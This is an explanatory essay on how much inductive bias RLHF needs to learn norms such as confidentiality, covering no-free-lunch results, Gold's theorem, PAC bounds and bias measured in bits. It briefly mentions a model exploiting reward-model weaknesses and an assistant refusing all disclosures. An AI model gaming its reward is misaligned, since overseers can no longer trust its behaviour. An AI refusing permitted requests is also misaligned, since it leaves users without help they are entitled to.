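# How much inductive bias training on human feedback needs to learn norms from a feasible number of samples

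## What does it mean to learn a norm from feedback, and why is bias needed?

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples it has seen. Every system that learns from examples has some, because examples alone never determine what to do with a new case. Developers shape much of a language model's conduct with human judgements. People look at a limited number of outputs and say which are better, and a training procedure changes the model accordingly. Developers hope that the model will learn general norms this way, such as the norm against betraying a confidence, and will follow them in situations that nobody judged. How many judgements this takes depends on the inductive bias the model starts with.

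### How training on human feedback works

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a pretrained model, a language model trained to predict text. Usually the model first learns to imitate answers that people have written. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the rest of the procedure into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model, and optimising the language model under a constraint.

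In the first step, people compare outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives between 6 and 36 pairs.

In the second step, the developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. If one answer scores d points more than another, the probability that a judge prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Each answer has an even chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, and an answer with a one-point lead has about a 73 per cent chance. Training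 adjusts the network's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only an estimate, so maximising its score without limit can lead to answers that exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore maximise the average score minus a constant times a KL penalty, which grows as the language model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. This penalty can also be read as a prior.

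RLHF is now only one part of post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses a program to check answers. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that by 2026 several developers were training specialist models and then merging them into one. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code, but no program can check whether somebody ought to have kept a secret. Training on norms of that sort still depends on judgements from people or from a model used in their place.

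### From preferences to norms

A norm is a rule about which kinds of act are required, forbidden or permitted in which circumstances. A preference, as RLHF collects it, records only which of two pieces of text a judge chose. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell Tom what Anna earns, which Anna mentioned in confidence. One draft answer gives the figure, another politely declines, and the judge picks the second. The judge may have chosen it because it kept Anna's confidence, or because they liked its tone.

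The norm also covers Anna's medical history, Tom's debts, and every other secret that no judge will ever see, but a list of preferences, however long, covers only the cases on it. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons also fix only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction. A comparison can show that declining is better than telling, but not whether telling is forbidden or merely second best.

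Whose norm the learner picks up is a separate question. Ouyang and colleagues said that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. The difficulty described below would arise even if all the judges agreed and never made a mistake.

### A norm about confidences

Suppose that 20 yes/no features describe every situation in which someone might pass on information. Four of them are whether the speaker shared the information in confidence, whether the speaker has agreed to its being passed on, whether anybody is in danger, and whether the information is about health. The other sixteen cover such things as whether the listener is a relative or the information is in writing. Together, the features allow 2^20 combinations, or 1,048,576 different cases.

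The norm to learn forbids passing on information if the speaker told it in confidence, the speaker has not agreed, and nobody is in danger. It is a conjunction of these three conditions, and the other seventeen features make no difference. Real prompts are text, not lists of features, and real feedback usually comes as comparisons, but for simplicity each sample here is a single case labelled "forbidden" or "permitted". Five samples have come in.

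| Information | In confidence? | Speaker agreed? | Danger? | About health? | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's diagnosis | yes | no | no | yes | forbidden |
| A colleague's holiday plans | no | no | no | no | permitted |
| A friend's engagement | yes | yes | no | no | permitted |
| A neighbour's plan to burn down a shop | yes | no | yes | no | permitted |
| A cousin's pregnancy | yes | no | no | yes | forbidden |

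The intended norm fits all five cases, but so do other rules. One forbids passing on anything about health. Another forbids passing on health information that somebody told in confidence. A third is a bare list that forbids the two cases the judges forbade and permits everything else. These rules give different answers on new cases, such as whether to pass on a salary that a friend mentioned in confidence, with no agreement and no danger, or a bad knee that a stranger on a train talked about openly.

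| Rule | The friend's salary | The stranger's knee |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, no agreement, no danger | forbidden | permitted |
| Anything about health | permitted | forbidden |
| Health information told in confidence | permitted | permitted |
| Only the two cases already forbidden | permitted | permitted |

Asking a judge about the salary would eliminate the last three rules in the table. It would not eliminate a rule that differs from the intended norm only when the information is in writing and the listener is a relative, if no judged case had both features. More samples eliminate more of the wrong rules, but some remain until every case has been judged.

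### Why the samples cannot choose the rule

For any case that nobody has judged, each rule that fits the judgements so far and forbids the case can be paired with another that permits it and agrees with the first everywhere else. Half of the rules that fit therefore forbid the case and half permit it, whether the learner has seen five samples or half a million. A learner that gives all these rules equal weight can do no better than chance on unjudged cases.

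Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove this by counting. With n possible cases, k possible labels and m cases observed, k^(n−m) rules fit the observations. For any unseen case and any label, k^(n−m−1) of these rules give the case that label. This is a share of 1/k, or one half when the labels are "forbidden" and "permitted".

The result is one of the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer introduced to machine learning in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restates a version in which every learner's accuracy on unseen examples, averaged over all possible yes/no problems, is 50 per cent, no better than guessing. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Bowls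 of oatmeal are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six, so there are four possible ways to label the other two as tasty or not. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the theorem's use of an average that gives every possible rule the same weight. They say this amounts to assuming a world in which past cases carry no information about new ones, where all learners do equally badly, and they argue that Wolpert has given no good reason to think the world is like that. They do accept the weaker claim that for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. This is enough to imply that a learner able to extract the confidentiality norm from a modest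 number of samples has some preference that suits that norm, and that the same preference will hinder it on other norms.

Goldblum and colleagues also reject the pessimistic reading, on empirical grounds. They show that real data are far more regular than random data, meaning that a short computer program can reproduce them. Neural networks have a matching bias. GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and even untrained networks with random weights favoured simple continuations. Learning can succeed if the world tends to follow simple rules and the learner is biased towards them.

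This is a good answer to the claim that learning is impossible in general, but it does not ensure that the learner finds the intended norm in the confidentiality example. The health rule is the simplest of the four when simplicity is measured by the number of features, since it has one condition and the intended norm has three. A learner that simply preferred shorter rules would wrongly choose the health rule and reveal the friend's salary.

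Ebtekar and colleagues stress that simplicity also depends on the language used to write the rules. If the learner's vocabulary already has a single term for "breach of confidence", the intended norm is as short as the health rule. They illustrate this with a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps round at 19. The function returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The rules "return x" and "return x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11)" both fit, but for 0 the first returns 0 and the second returns 9. Each rule belongs to a family of only 361 candidates. A learner restricted to either family has a strong bias, and whether that bias helps depends on which family it is. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for this dependence, in which a learner's performance on new cases depends on how well its preferences match the rules that actually occur.

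A learner with no initial bias can't acquire one from data alone, even after mastering norms about promises, gossip and theft. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning a bias from earlier problems. If a learner starts with no preferences at all, solving any number of problems leaves the next one completely open. This is less of an obstacle for RLHF because it starts with a pretrained model. The model has already learned from a great deal of text, and everything it brings to the feedback stage counts as bias, wherever it came from.

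In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) treat each setting of the reward model's weights as a hypothesis. A setting's credibility after training is proportional to the probability it gives to the judges' choices, multiplied by a prior that represents inductive bias, the limits on which hypotheses are available to the network. When two settings explain the choices equally well, only the prior can make one more credible than the other. They warn that a reward model trained on little feedback can wrongly score inputs it never saw in training. Extrapolation can also succeed. InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although its feedback data contained very few examples of either.

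### Knowing a norm and following it

"The model has learned the norm" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

A system represents the norm if something inside it distinguishes breaches of confidence from other disclosures. A model trained on a wide range of text may represent many norms in this sense, including some that contradict each other. Having these representations isn't enough for the model to identify which norms the judges apply.

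The reward model's task is to predict people's judgments, so it succeeds when its predictions match those judgments, including the mistaken ones. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so their choices reflected something besides a shared rule. If tired judges tend to mark down any answer that mentions illness, the best predictor of their choices will also give those answers lower scores, which makes it a worse guide to the norm.

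The language model itself has to act on the norm, and it can fail to do so even when the other two are in order. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model without really behaving better. A model can also fail by being too restrictive. An assistant that refuses to pass on anything about anybody will never break the confidentiality norm, but it gets the holiday plans, the engagement and the arson plot wrong.

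A number of samples that is enough to predict human judgements may not be enough to train a model to behave well. The InstructGPT work used human comparisons to train its reward model, but the roughly 31,000 prompts used in the final step had no human labels. Any errors the reward model made on cases people had not judged carried over into the language model's training, with no new judgements to correct them.

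Developers also cannot solve this problem simply by buying more data. The web edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that collecting preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) also observes that comparisons are a very limited way for people to say what they want. Even if each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts had tested a different case in the confidentiality example, which covers only one norm with 20 features, about 97 per cent of the cases would have gone unjudged. How much inductive bias does a learner need if it gets about that many samples?

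## What can be learned from examples, and from which kind of example?

For some classes of rules, no number of examples is enough if the examples are of the wrong kind. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967 in a paper on how a learner could pick out a language from its sentences. His results depend on the difference between positive evidence, which consists of examples of what a rule allows, and negative evidence, which is information that something is not allowed. A new nurse who listens to discreet colleagues for a month gets positive evidence about confidentiality, since everything they pass on is permitted. She gets negative evidence when one of them tells her that she shouldn't have mentioned a patient's name.

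### Identification in the limit

Gold treated a language as a set of strings. His definitions apply equally well to a norm if we treat it as the set of acts it permits. Examples arrive one at a time, without end, and after each one the learner names a rule from its hypothesis space. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, set out Gold's two conditions for success. From some point on, the learner must name the same rule every time, and that rule must be correct. The learner doesn't have to know when it has reached this point. It identifies a class of rules "in the limit" if it succeeds on every rule in the class, whatever the order of the examples, as long as every permitted act eventually appears.

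Suppose a firm has a rule about how many people an employee may tell a piece of news. Rule 1 permits telling one person, rule 2 permits telling one or two, and so on without end. Another rule permits telling any number. The learner sees only permitted acts, such as an employee telling three people. A learner that always guesses that the limit is the largest number seen so far will identify whichever numbered rule is true, because eventually somebody tells the maximum number of people and the guess never changes again. But if the unlimited rule is true, the guess keeps rising forever.

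No learner, however clever, can identify every rule in the class. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short version of the proof, in which an opponent chooses the examples. The opponent repeats acts that rule 1 permits until the learner guesses rule 1, then adds acts of telling two people until it guesses rule 2, then acts of telling three, and so on. If the learner never guesses the rule for some stage, the opponent continues with the same examples forever, and the learner fails to identify the rule they came from. If the learner guesses the rule at every stage, it changes its guess infinitely often, and the examples eventually include every number of people. Those examples are a fair presentation of the unlimited rule, but the learner never settles on it.

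Any class that contains all the finite sets and one infinite set contains a ladder like this. If the members of the infinite set are listed in some order, the steps of the ladder are the set of the first one, the set of the first two, the set of the first three, and so on. Lange and colleagues point out that many familiar classes therefore can't be learned in this setting, including the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

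Negative evidence removes the obstacle. Suppose every case now arrives labeled "permitted" or "forbidden", and the learner can list the rules and check what each one permits. After each case, it picks the first rule on the list that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong rule before the right one mislabels some case, and the learner rejects that rule for good when the case arrives. Only finitely many rules come before the right one, so the learner eventually reaches it and stays there. In the firm, the learner could start by guessing that employees may tell any number of people, and give up that guess the first time somebody got into trouble for telling too many.

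### What a bias can't fix

The proof of Gold's theorem covers every possible way of getting from examples to guesses, including those with an inductive bias. Johnson finds that several well-known books on language and the mind mistakenly limit the theorem to learners without one, and suppose that a sensible preference for simple or general rules would get round it. A bias only determines which rules the learner fails on. The learner that names the largest number seen so far fails on the unlimited rule. A learner that jumps to the unlimited rule after seeing ten different numbers gets that rule right, but fails on every numbered rule from 10 upwards.

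The difficulty comes from the way the rules nest inside one another, not from their number or complexity. Johnson notes that an infinite class in which no two rules share an example is trivially easy to learn, because a single example identifies the rule.

Gold's theorem became famous as an argument that children must have innate knowledge of grammar. Johnson rejects this use because identification in the limit is so unlike what children do. A child learns from ordinary conversation rather than from examples chosen by an opponent, and she has to finish in a reasonable time. He cites an estimate that children acquire their language after about 4,280,000 sentences. Gold's definition sets no deadline. If it did, and an opponent still chose the examples, a learner could not be guaranteed to distinguish even two overlapping rules, because every example before the deadline could fit both.

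The confidentiality example shows that learnability in the limit can be a weak guarantee. The example has a finite number of cases, and therefore a finite number of possible rules, and a learner can eventually identify the correct rule in any finite class from positive examples alone. But if the class contains every possible rule, the learner may have to see every permitted case before it identifies the correct one.

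### When positive examples are enough

In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for learning a class of rules from positive examples. She defined a telltale for a rule as a finite set of cases that the rule permits and that no narrower rule in the class permits in full. A narrower rule permits some, but not all, of the same cases and no others. A learner can identify the class from positive examples if and only if every rule has a telltale whose members a computer program can list. In the firm, the telltale for rule 3 is a single act of telling three people. The unlimited rule has no telltale, because any finite set of acts includes a largest number of people told, and the rule with that number permits every act in the set.

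The intended confidentiality norm permits 917,504 of the 1,048,576 cases, including three of the five judged samples. If the class contains only norms that forbid one combination of conditions, these three samples are a telltale for the intended norm. A narrower norm, one that permits only some of the same cases, would have to drop at least one of the intended norm's three conditions, and would then forbid the colleague's holiday plans, the friend's engagement or the neighbour's arson plot. If the class contains every possible rule, the telltale must include all 917,504 permitted cases, because for any case left out, there is a narrower rule that permits all the others.

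The rule against passing on anything about health also permits these three samples, but a later positive example, such as the stranger's bad knee, can eliminate it.

Positive examples, which show only permitted behavior, cannot eliminate a rule that permits everything the true norm permits and more. Linguists call this the subset problem. For example, a learner might forbid breaches of confidence only when the information is about health, and so wrongly permit revealing a salary that a friend disclosed in confidence. However long the learner watches discreet people, it will never see them do anything that its rule forbids.

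Under one proposed remedy, the subset principle, the learner guesses the narrowest rule that fits. In the class of all rules, that is just a list of the cases seen so far, so the principle only produces useful generalisations if something else has already restricted the class. Lange and colleagues also describe a class that a learner can identify in the limit only if it sometimes guesses too broadly. Small changes to a class can determine whether it is learnable. Angluin showed that one family of simple text patterns is learnable from positive examples when each repeatable part has to appear at least once. If the parts may be absent, the family is unlearnable for any alphabet of two or more letters.

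### The size principle

People do seem to learn from what they never observe. If the nurse hears her colleagues discuss a hundred matters, none of them confidential, she may suspect that confidential matters shouldn't be discussed. Probability theory can justify her suspicion, given an assumption about where the examples come from.

Suppose each example is drawn at random from the cases the true rule permits. A rule h that permits |h| cases then gives each of them a probability of 1/|h|, and a particular sequence of n examples a probability of 1/|h|^n. If two rules both permit all the examples, but one permits half as many cases as the other, the examples are 2^n times as probable under the narrower rule. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum called this the size principle.

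The rule "pass on only what nobody told you in confidence" permits 524,288 cases, half of the 1,048,576 that "pass on anything" permits. After five examples, none of them confidential, the evidence favours the narrower rule by 2^5, or 32 to 1. A learner that began with equal confidence in the two rules now gives the narrower one a probability of about 97 per cent. A learner whose prior favoured the broader rule by 100 to 1 still prefers it by about 3 to 1, and switches to the narrower rule at the seventh example, when the evidence reaches 128 to 1.

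The size principle works much more slowly when the rules are close in size. The intended norm permits seven eighths of all cases, so each example favours it over "pass on anything" by only 8 to 7, and it takes 26 examples to reach a ratio of 32 to 1. Reaching the same ratio against a rule that matches the norm but permits one extra breach would take about 3.2 million examples, three times as many as there are cases. The size principle is therefore effective against rules that are far too broad, but whether the learner rejects small exceptions depends almost entirely on the prior.

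It also depends on the examples being drawn from the permitted cases. When a judge labels cases that somebody else picked, every rule that fits the labels predicts them all with certainty, so it makes no difference how many cases a rule permits. Feedback-based training is closer to this situation, since the cases come from users' prompts and the model's own answers.

### Learning from random examples

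Random sampling avoids Gold's theorem because an opponent no longer chooses the examples. Misleading sequences are still possible, but their probability shrinks towards zero. In 1969 James Horning applied this idea to grammars that assign each sentence a probability. His learner multiplies each grammar's prior probability by the probability that the grammar assigns to the sentences seen so far, and picks the grammar with the highest product. For probabilistic context-free grammars, a broad class, it settles on a correct grammar with probability one. Horning assumed that the sentences were independent draws from the true grammar and that the prior gave every grammar in the class a probability above zero.

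Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, went much further by letting the input come from any computer program that can flip coins, which rules out very little. Their learner looks for the shortest program that reproduces the input so far and predicts whatever that program would produce next. In effect, a program's prior probability halves with each extra bit of length. They prove that this learner comes to predict the language accurately, can judge which sentences are grammatical, and abandons overly broad rules because the extra sentences they allow never appear.

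These results rest on a theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978. It puts a finite limit, proportional to the length of the program that produced the input, on the learner's total squared prediction error over an endless input. The learner can therefore make fewer mistakes on a rule that is short in the learner's own language.

The choice of programming language makes no difference in the limit, but it makes a large difference before then. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) explains that the length of the shortest program differs by at most a fixed constant between any two general-purpose programming languages, but that the choice is crucial for making learning feasible in practice. If a norm takes 20 more bits to write in one language than in another, its prior is about a million times lower in the first language, and the learner needs 20 more examples that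 each double the odds to make up for it.

Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that their learner makes calculations no computer can carry out and has access to unlimited data. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) outlines a version that a computer could run, for independent samples from any computable distribution, but it also assumes an unlimited supply of samples. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) takes the same approach with a learner that searches a space of all computations.

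Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object to taking such results as proof that learning needs no constraints. They argue that Chater and Vitányi can handle more languages because their proof assumes fewer kinds of data. Gold made a similar trade in 1967, when he showed that a learner could identify every computable language from positive examples if a certain kind of computable process generated the examples. Kodner and colleagues add that every algorithm they know of for learning the class of all computable languages takes infeasible amounts of time and data. They conclude that feasible learning requires a restricted hypothesis space.

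They are right about speed, but a prior that strongly favours some hypotheses can have the same effect as restricting the hypothesis space. A list of 33,000 labelled cases from the confidentiality example, one for each of InstructGPT's comparison prompts, takes about 693,000 bits at 21 bits each. If a norm needed a million bits to write down, a learner that preferred short programs would choose the list and learn nothing about unjudged cases. The norm would still be in its hypothesis space, but the learner would not pick it with that much data.

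### Asking questions, and the cost of computing

A learner can do better if it chooses its own examples. In 1987 Angluin studied a learner that may ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the rule permits a particular case. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either accepts the proposal or provides a counterexample, which is a case the proposal gets wrong. Her algorithm learns any finite automaton, a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and has a fixed number of internal states. The number of questions grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

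Membership queries would help greatly with the confidentiality norm. The learner starts from the case of disclosing the friend's diagnosis, which it knows is forbidden. It changes one feature at a time and asks a judge about each new case. The judge's answer changes to "permitted" when the information is no longer confidential, when the friend has agreed, and when somebody is in danger. Changing any of the other seventeen features leaves the answer the same. Twenty questions are enough to find the norm exactly, provided the learner already knows that the norm forbids a single combination of conditions.

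Developers can ask membership queries by choosing which outputs to show judges. But nobody can answer an equivalence query about a neural network, because no judge can inspect all its weights and produce a case where it goes wrong. Developers have to search for such cases by testing.

Even when the examples contain enough information, finding the rule may take too much computing. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved this in 1989 for finite automata, logical formulas and some shallow neural networks, assuming that certain standard encryption schemes are hard to break. The number of examples needed is modest in each case, but no efficient algorithm can predict new labels even slightly better than guessing.

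The proof turns a code into a learning problem. Each example is an encrypted message, its label is one bit of the original text, and the rule to learn is decryption with a secret key. In a public-key system anybody can encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper could make as many labelled examples as she wanted. If a learning algorithm could predict the labels of new messages efficiently, she could use it to break the code.

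With Angluin's algorithm, a learner can overcome this obstacle for finite automata by asking questions. But Angluin and Michael Kharitonov later proved that general logical formulas remain hard to learn even with membership queries. These are worst-case results, and the norms people live by are not designed to be secret. Still, these results mean that a sample count alone can't establish that a learner will find the rule.

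### Human feedback as evidence

When a judge prefers the answer that keeps Anna's salary private, the model gets some negative evidence about the answer that revealed it. Linguists widely assume that children learn to speak with little or no such evidence. In Chater and Vitányi's description of this view, children are rarely told that a sentence is ungrammatical and seem unwilling to use the information when they are. A language model trained on feedback is better off than a child in this respect, and Gold's obstacle doesn't apply to it in the same way.

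The subset problem can return because of gaps in the feedback. Gold's proof that negative evidence is enough assumes that every case eventually gets a label, but judges see only what the model writes. If the model never reveals a friend's salary during training, nobody marks it down for doing so, and a rule that permits this can survive. The training stage in which the model imitates answers written by people supplies only positive examples.

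Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, dispute the contrast with children and argue that conversation is full of feedback. A child learns from a nod that she was understood, and from a request for clarification that something was wrong. They also cite experiments in which people needed feedback to learn some structures in an artificial language. They compare pretraining to passive exposure to language, and RLHF to an idealised form of the correction that children get by talking to people.

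They support this with a small comparison of two OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family: davinci, a pretrained model, and text-davinci-003, which was also trained with RLHF. Both had to continue sentence openings such as "The dog with the cats" with "is" or "are". People often choose the wrong verb when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. Across nine types of sentence, davinci's scores were uncorrelated with human scores (−0.04), while those of text-davinci-003 had a correlation of 0.86. Text-davinci-003 matched people more closely partly because it made the same mistakes. On sentences like the example above, davinci was right 97 per cent of the time and text-davinci-003 only 28 per cent.

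Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues call the results preliminary. The correlations rest on nine data points, with one completion per sentence. The researchers doubt that feedback causes these errors in people. They suggest that the errors were already in the pretraining text and that judges may have unknowingly favoured answers containing them.

The choice of models is also a problem. The comparison treats RLHF as the main difference between the two, but according to OpenAI's model index, text-davinci-003 descends from a later base model, code-davinci-002, so some of the difference in results may come from pretraining. A fairer test would compare one model before and after RLHF. If the effect held up, it would mean that a small amount of feedback can change which of its existing patterns a model uses to answer, and that the new pattern can be further from the correct rule than the old one.

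## How many examples does a space of possible rules demand?

The number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rules it could adopt, provided the examples are random and correctly labelled. This result is part of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. David Haussler's *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* explains that the name means the learner must, with high probability, find a rule that is a good approximation of the true one. Unlike Gold's learners, which had unlimited time but had to end up exactly right, a PAC learner has to finish after a fixed number of samples but may make a few mistakes.

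### Ruling out the bad rules

The calculation uses four quantities. The number of samples is m, and the number of rules in the hypothesis space H is |H|. A rule's error is the probability that it gives the wrong answer for a new case. The largest acceptable error is ε (epsilon), and the largest acceptable probability of learning a rule with a greater error is δ (delta). If ε and δ are both 0.05, the learner must have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding a rule that is right at least 95 per cent of the time.

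Velegkas (2018) explains that the learner needs the allowance δ because a random sample may be uninformative through bad luck, for example if the same case comes up again and again. The learner also needs ε because even an ordinary sample is finite and can miss some details of the cases.

A rule counts as bad if its error is above ε. A bad rule agrees with one random sample with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If ε is 0.05, a bad rule has at most a 0.6 per cent chance of agreeing with all of 100 random samples.

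This is a small chance, but there may be billions of bad rules. The probability that at least one of them survives is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Since there are at most |H| bad rules, this sum is at most |H|e^(−εm). To bring it down to δ, the learner needs

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With this many samples, it probably doesn't matter how the learner chooses among the rules that fit, because the samples have ruled out all the bad ones. Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a bound of this kind in 1987, and Haussler's *Quantifying Inductive Bias* (1988) applied Valiant's framework to the learning algorithms then used in AI.

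### What a restriction on the rules saves

The table applies the formula to the confidentiality example, with its 20 yes/no features, and sets ε and δ to 0.05. A conjunction forbids one combination of conditions. Each feature must be present, must be absent, or doesn't matter, so there are 3^20 conjunctions. The table also includes spaces defined by binary parameters, as in some theories of grammar and morality.

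| Hypothesis space | Number of rules | Samples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible rule | 2^1,048,576 | about 14.5 million |
| All conjunctions | about 3.5 billion | 500 |
| 30 binary parameters | about 1.1 billion | 476 |
| Conjunctions of at most three conditions | 9,921 | 244 |
| 10 binary parameters | 1,024 | 199 |

The figure in the first row is larger than the number of cases, partly because random sampling repeats some cases and partly because the bound is conservative. If all cases were equally likely, about 3.1 million samples would cover 95 per cent of them, and a learner that memorised the answers would meet the target. With no restriction on the rules, learning amounts to little more than memorisation.

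Restricting the rules to conjunctions cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 29,000. Limiting the conjunctions to three conditions leaves one in 350,000 of those rules but only halves the number of samples. At this level of error, doubling the number of rules adds 14 samples. Whether the learner assumes that norms have some definite form therefore matters much more than how many rules of that form it considers.

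Limiting the length of rules saves more samples as the number of features grows. With 1,000 features instead of 20, the same formula gives about 22,000 samples for learning an arbitrary conjunction and about 480 for learning one with at most three conditions. A learner working with text, where almost anything could be relevant, can therefore save many samples by assuming that only a few things are.

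The formula gives a number of samples that is always enough, but fewer are often sufficient. If all cases are equally likely and the learner keeps only the conditions shared by every forbidden case it has seen, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding the confidentiality norm exactly after about 100 samples, a fifth of the figure in the table. As Haussler points out, PAC bounds cover the worst rule in the class and the worst distribution of cases, so they are poor predictors of how quickly a particular learner will improve.

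### Infinite spaces

The formula is no use if the space contains infinitely many rules. For example, infinitely many norms forbid passing on news that is between a and b days old, because a and b can be any numbers. But these norms cannot produce every pattern of answers. For news of two different ages, they can produce all four possible pairs of answers. For three ages, no such norm forbids the newest and oldest news but permits the news in between.

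The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a hypothesis space is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for these norms. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, proposed using it as a measure of bias, with a lower dimension meaning a stronger bias. Haussler's overview gives a bound in which the VC dimension d takes the place of the number of rules:

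m ≥ (1/(ε(1 − √ε)))(2d ln(6/ε) + ln(2/δ)).

With ε and δ at 0.05, this bound gives about 590 samples for the norms about the age of news. The bound can also help with large finite spaces. Suppose a norm assigns each of the 20 features points for or against disclosure and forbids disclosure when the total passes some threshold. Such norms have a VC dimension of 21, so about 5,300 samples are enough. Norms that weigh considerations against one another are therefore harder to learn than a single conjunction, but far easier than an arbitrary rule.

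### Restrictions and preferences

These bounds are of little help with large neural networks. A reward model with six billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(96 billion) possible settings. The formula for finite spaces then gives a bound of about 1.3 trillion samples. InstructGPT's reward model learned something useful from comparisons covering only 33,000 prompts.

The bounds above count only what *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls a restriction bias, which limits the rules a learner can adopt. A learner can also have a preference bias, which makes it favour some of the available rules over others. The union bound can take account of this if the allowance δ is divided among the rules in proportion to their prior probabilities. A learner that always picks the most probable rule that fits then needs

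m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)),

where p is the prior probability of the true norm. The true norm always fits, so the learner never has to settle for a rule with a lower prior. If the norm starts with a probability of one in a million, 336 samples are enough, however many other rules the space contains.

A high enough prior can therefore limit the number of samples needed without the restricted hypothesis space that Kodner and colleagues called for. But developers have no way to tell from a network's weights how high its prior is for the norm about confidences.

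### The cost of the search

Haussler proved that, even among conjunctions, finding the shortest rule that fits a set of samples is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Haussler suggested a quicker method that repeatedly adds whichever condition rules out the most permitted cases. If the true norm has p conditions, this method finds a rule with at most about p ln m + 1 conditions. Under the resulting bound, fewer than 3,000 samples are enough for a norm with three conditions among 1,000 features. That is several times the 480 needed to learn the shortest rule, but the method runs quickly.

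A larger space of possible rules can even make the search easier. Suppose a norm forbids two combinations of conditions, such as sharing confidential news without the speaker's agreement and sharing health information about a child. With 20 features, about 940 samples are enough to learn a norm of this form. But Haussler reports that no efficient algorithm can reliably find a rule of this form unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

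A learner can avoid the difficult search by considering a larger set of rules. The rule "A and B, or C and D" is equivalent to "A or C, and A or D, and B or C, and B or D", so the learner can consider every rule that joins clauses like "A or C" with "and". It lists the 800 possible clauses and crosses out any that is false in some forbidden case. This is easy to compute, but there are 2^800 such rules, so the bound rises about twelvefold, to about 11,150 judgements.

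### Measuring the bias in bits

Sample complexity fixes the learner's bias and asks how much data it needs. The question can also be turned round, to ask how much bias a learner needs when the data are fixed. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, call the answer inductive bias complexity. They take all the rules in a very broad space that fit the training data, and ask what share of them also do well on new cases. The measure is minus the logarithm of that share:

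I = −log P(error on new cases ≤ ε, given that the rule fits the training data).

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If half the rules that fit the examples generalise well, the learner needs one bit of bias, and if one in 1,024 does, it needs ten bits.

If the confidentiality example is reduced to its four named features (confidence, agreement, danger and health), there are 16 cases and 65,536 possible rules. The five samples from the original table cover only four cases, because the friend's diagnosis and the cousin's pregnancy have the same features. The samples leave the other 12 cases undecided, so 2^12, or 4,096, rules fit them. Only one of those rules is the intended norm, and picking it out takes 12 bits of information.

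If the learner considers only conjunctions, it starts with 81 rules, and nine of them fit the five samples. Eight of these nine mention health, and the other is the intended norm.

| | Every possible rule | Conjunctions only |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the space | 65,536 | 81 |
| Rules that fit the five samples | 4,096 | 9 |
| Bias needed to find the exact norm | 12 bits | 3.2 bits |
| Bias needed if one of the 16 cases may be wrong | 8.3 bits | 2.2 bits |
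| Bias needed for the exact norm once a judge has forbidden disclosing the salary | 11 bits | 0 bits |

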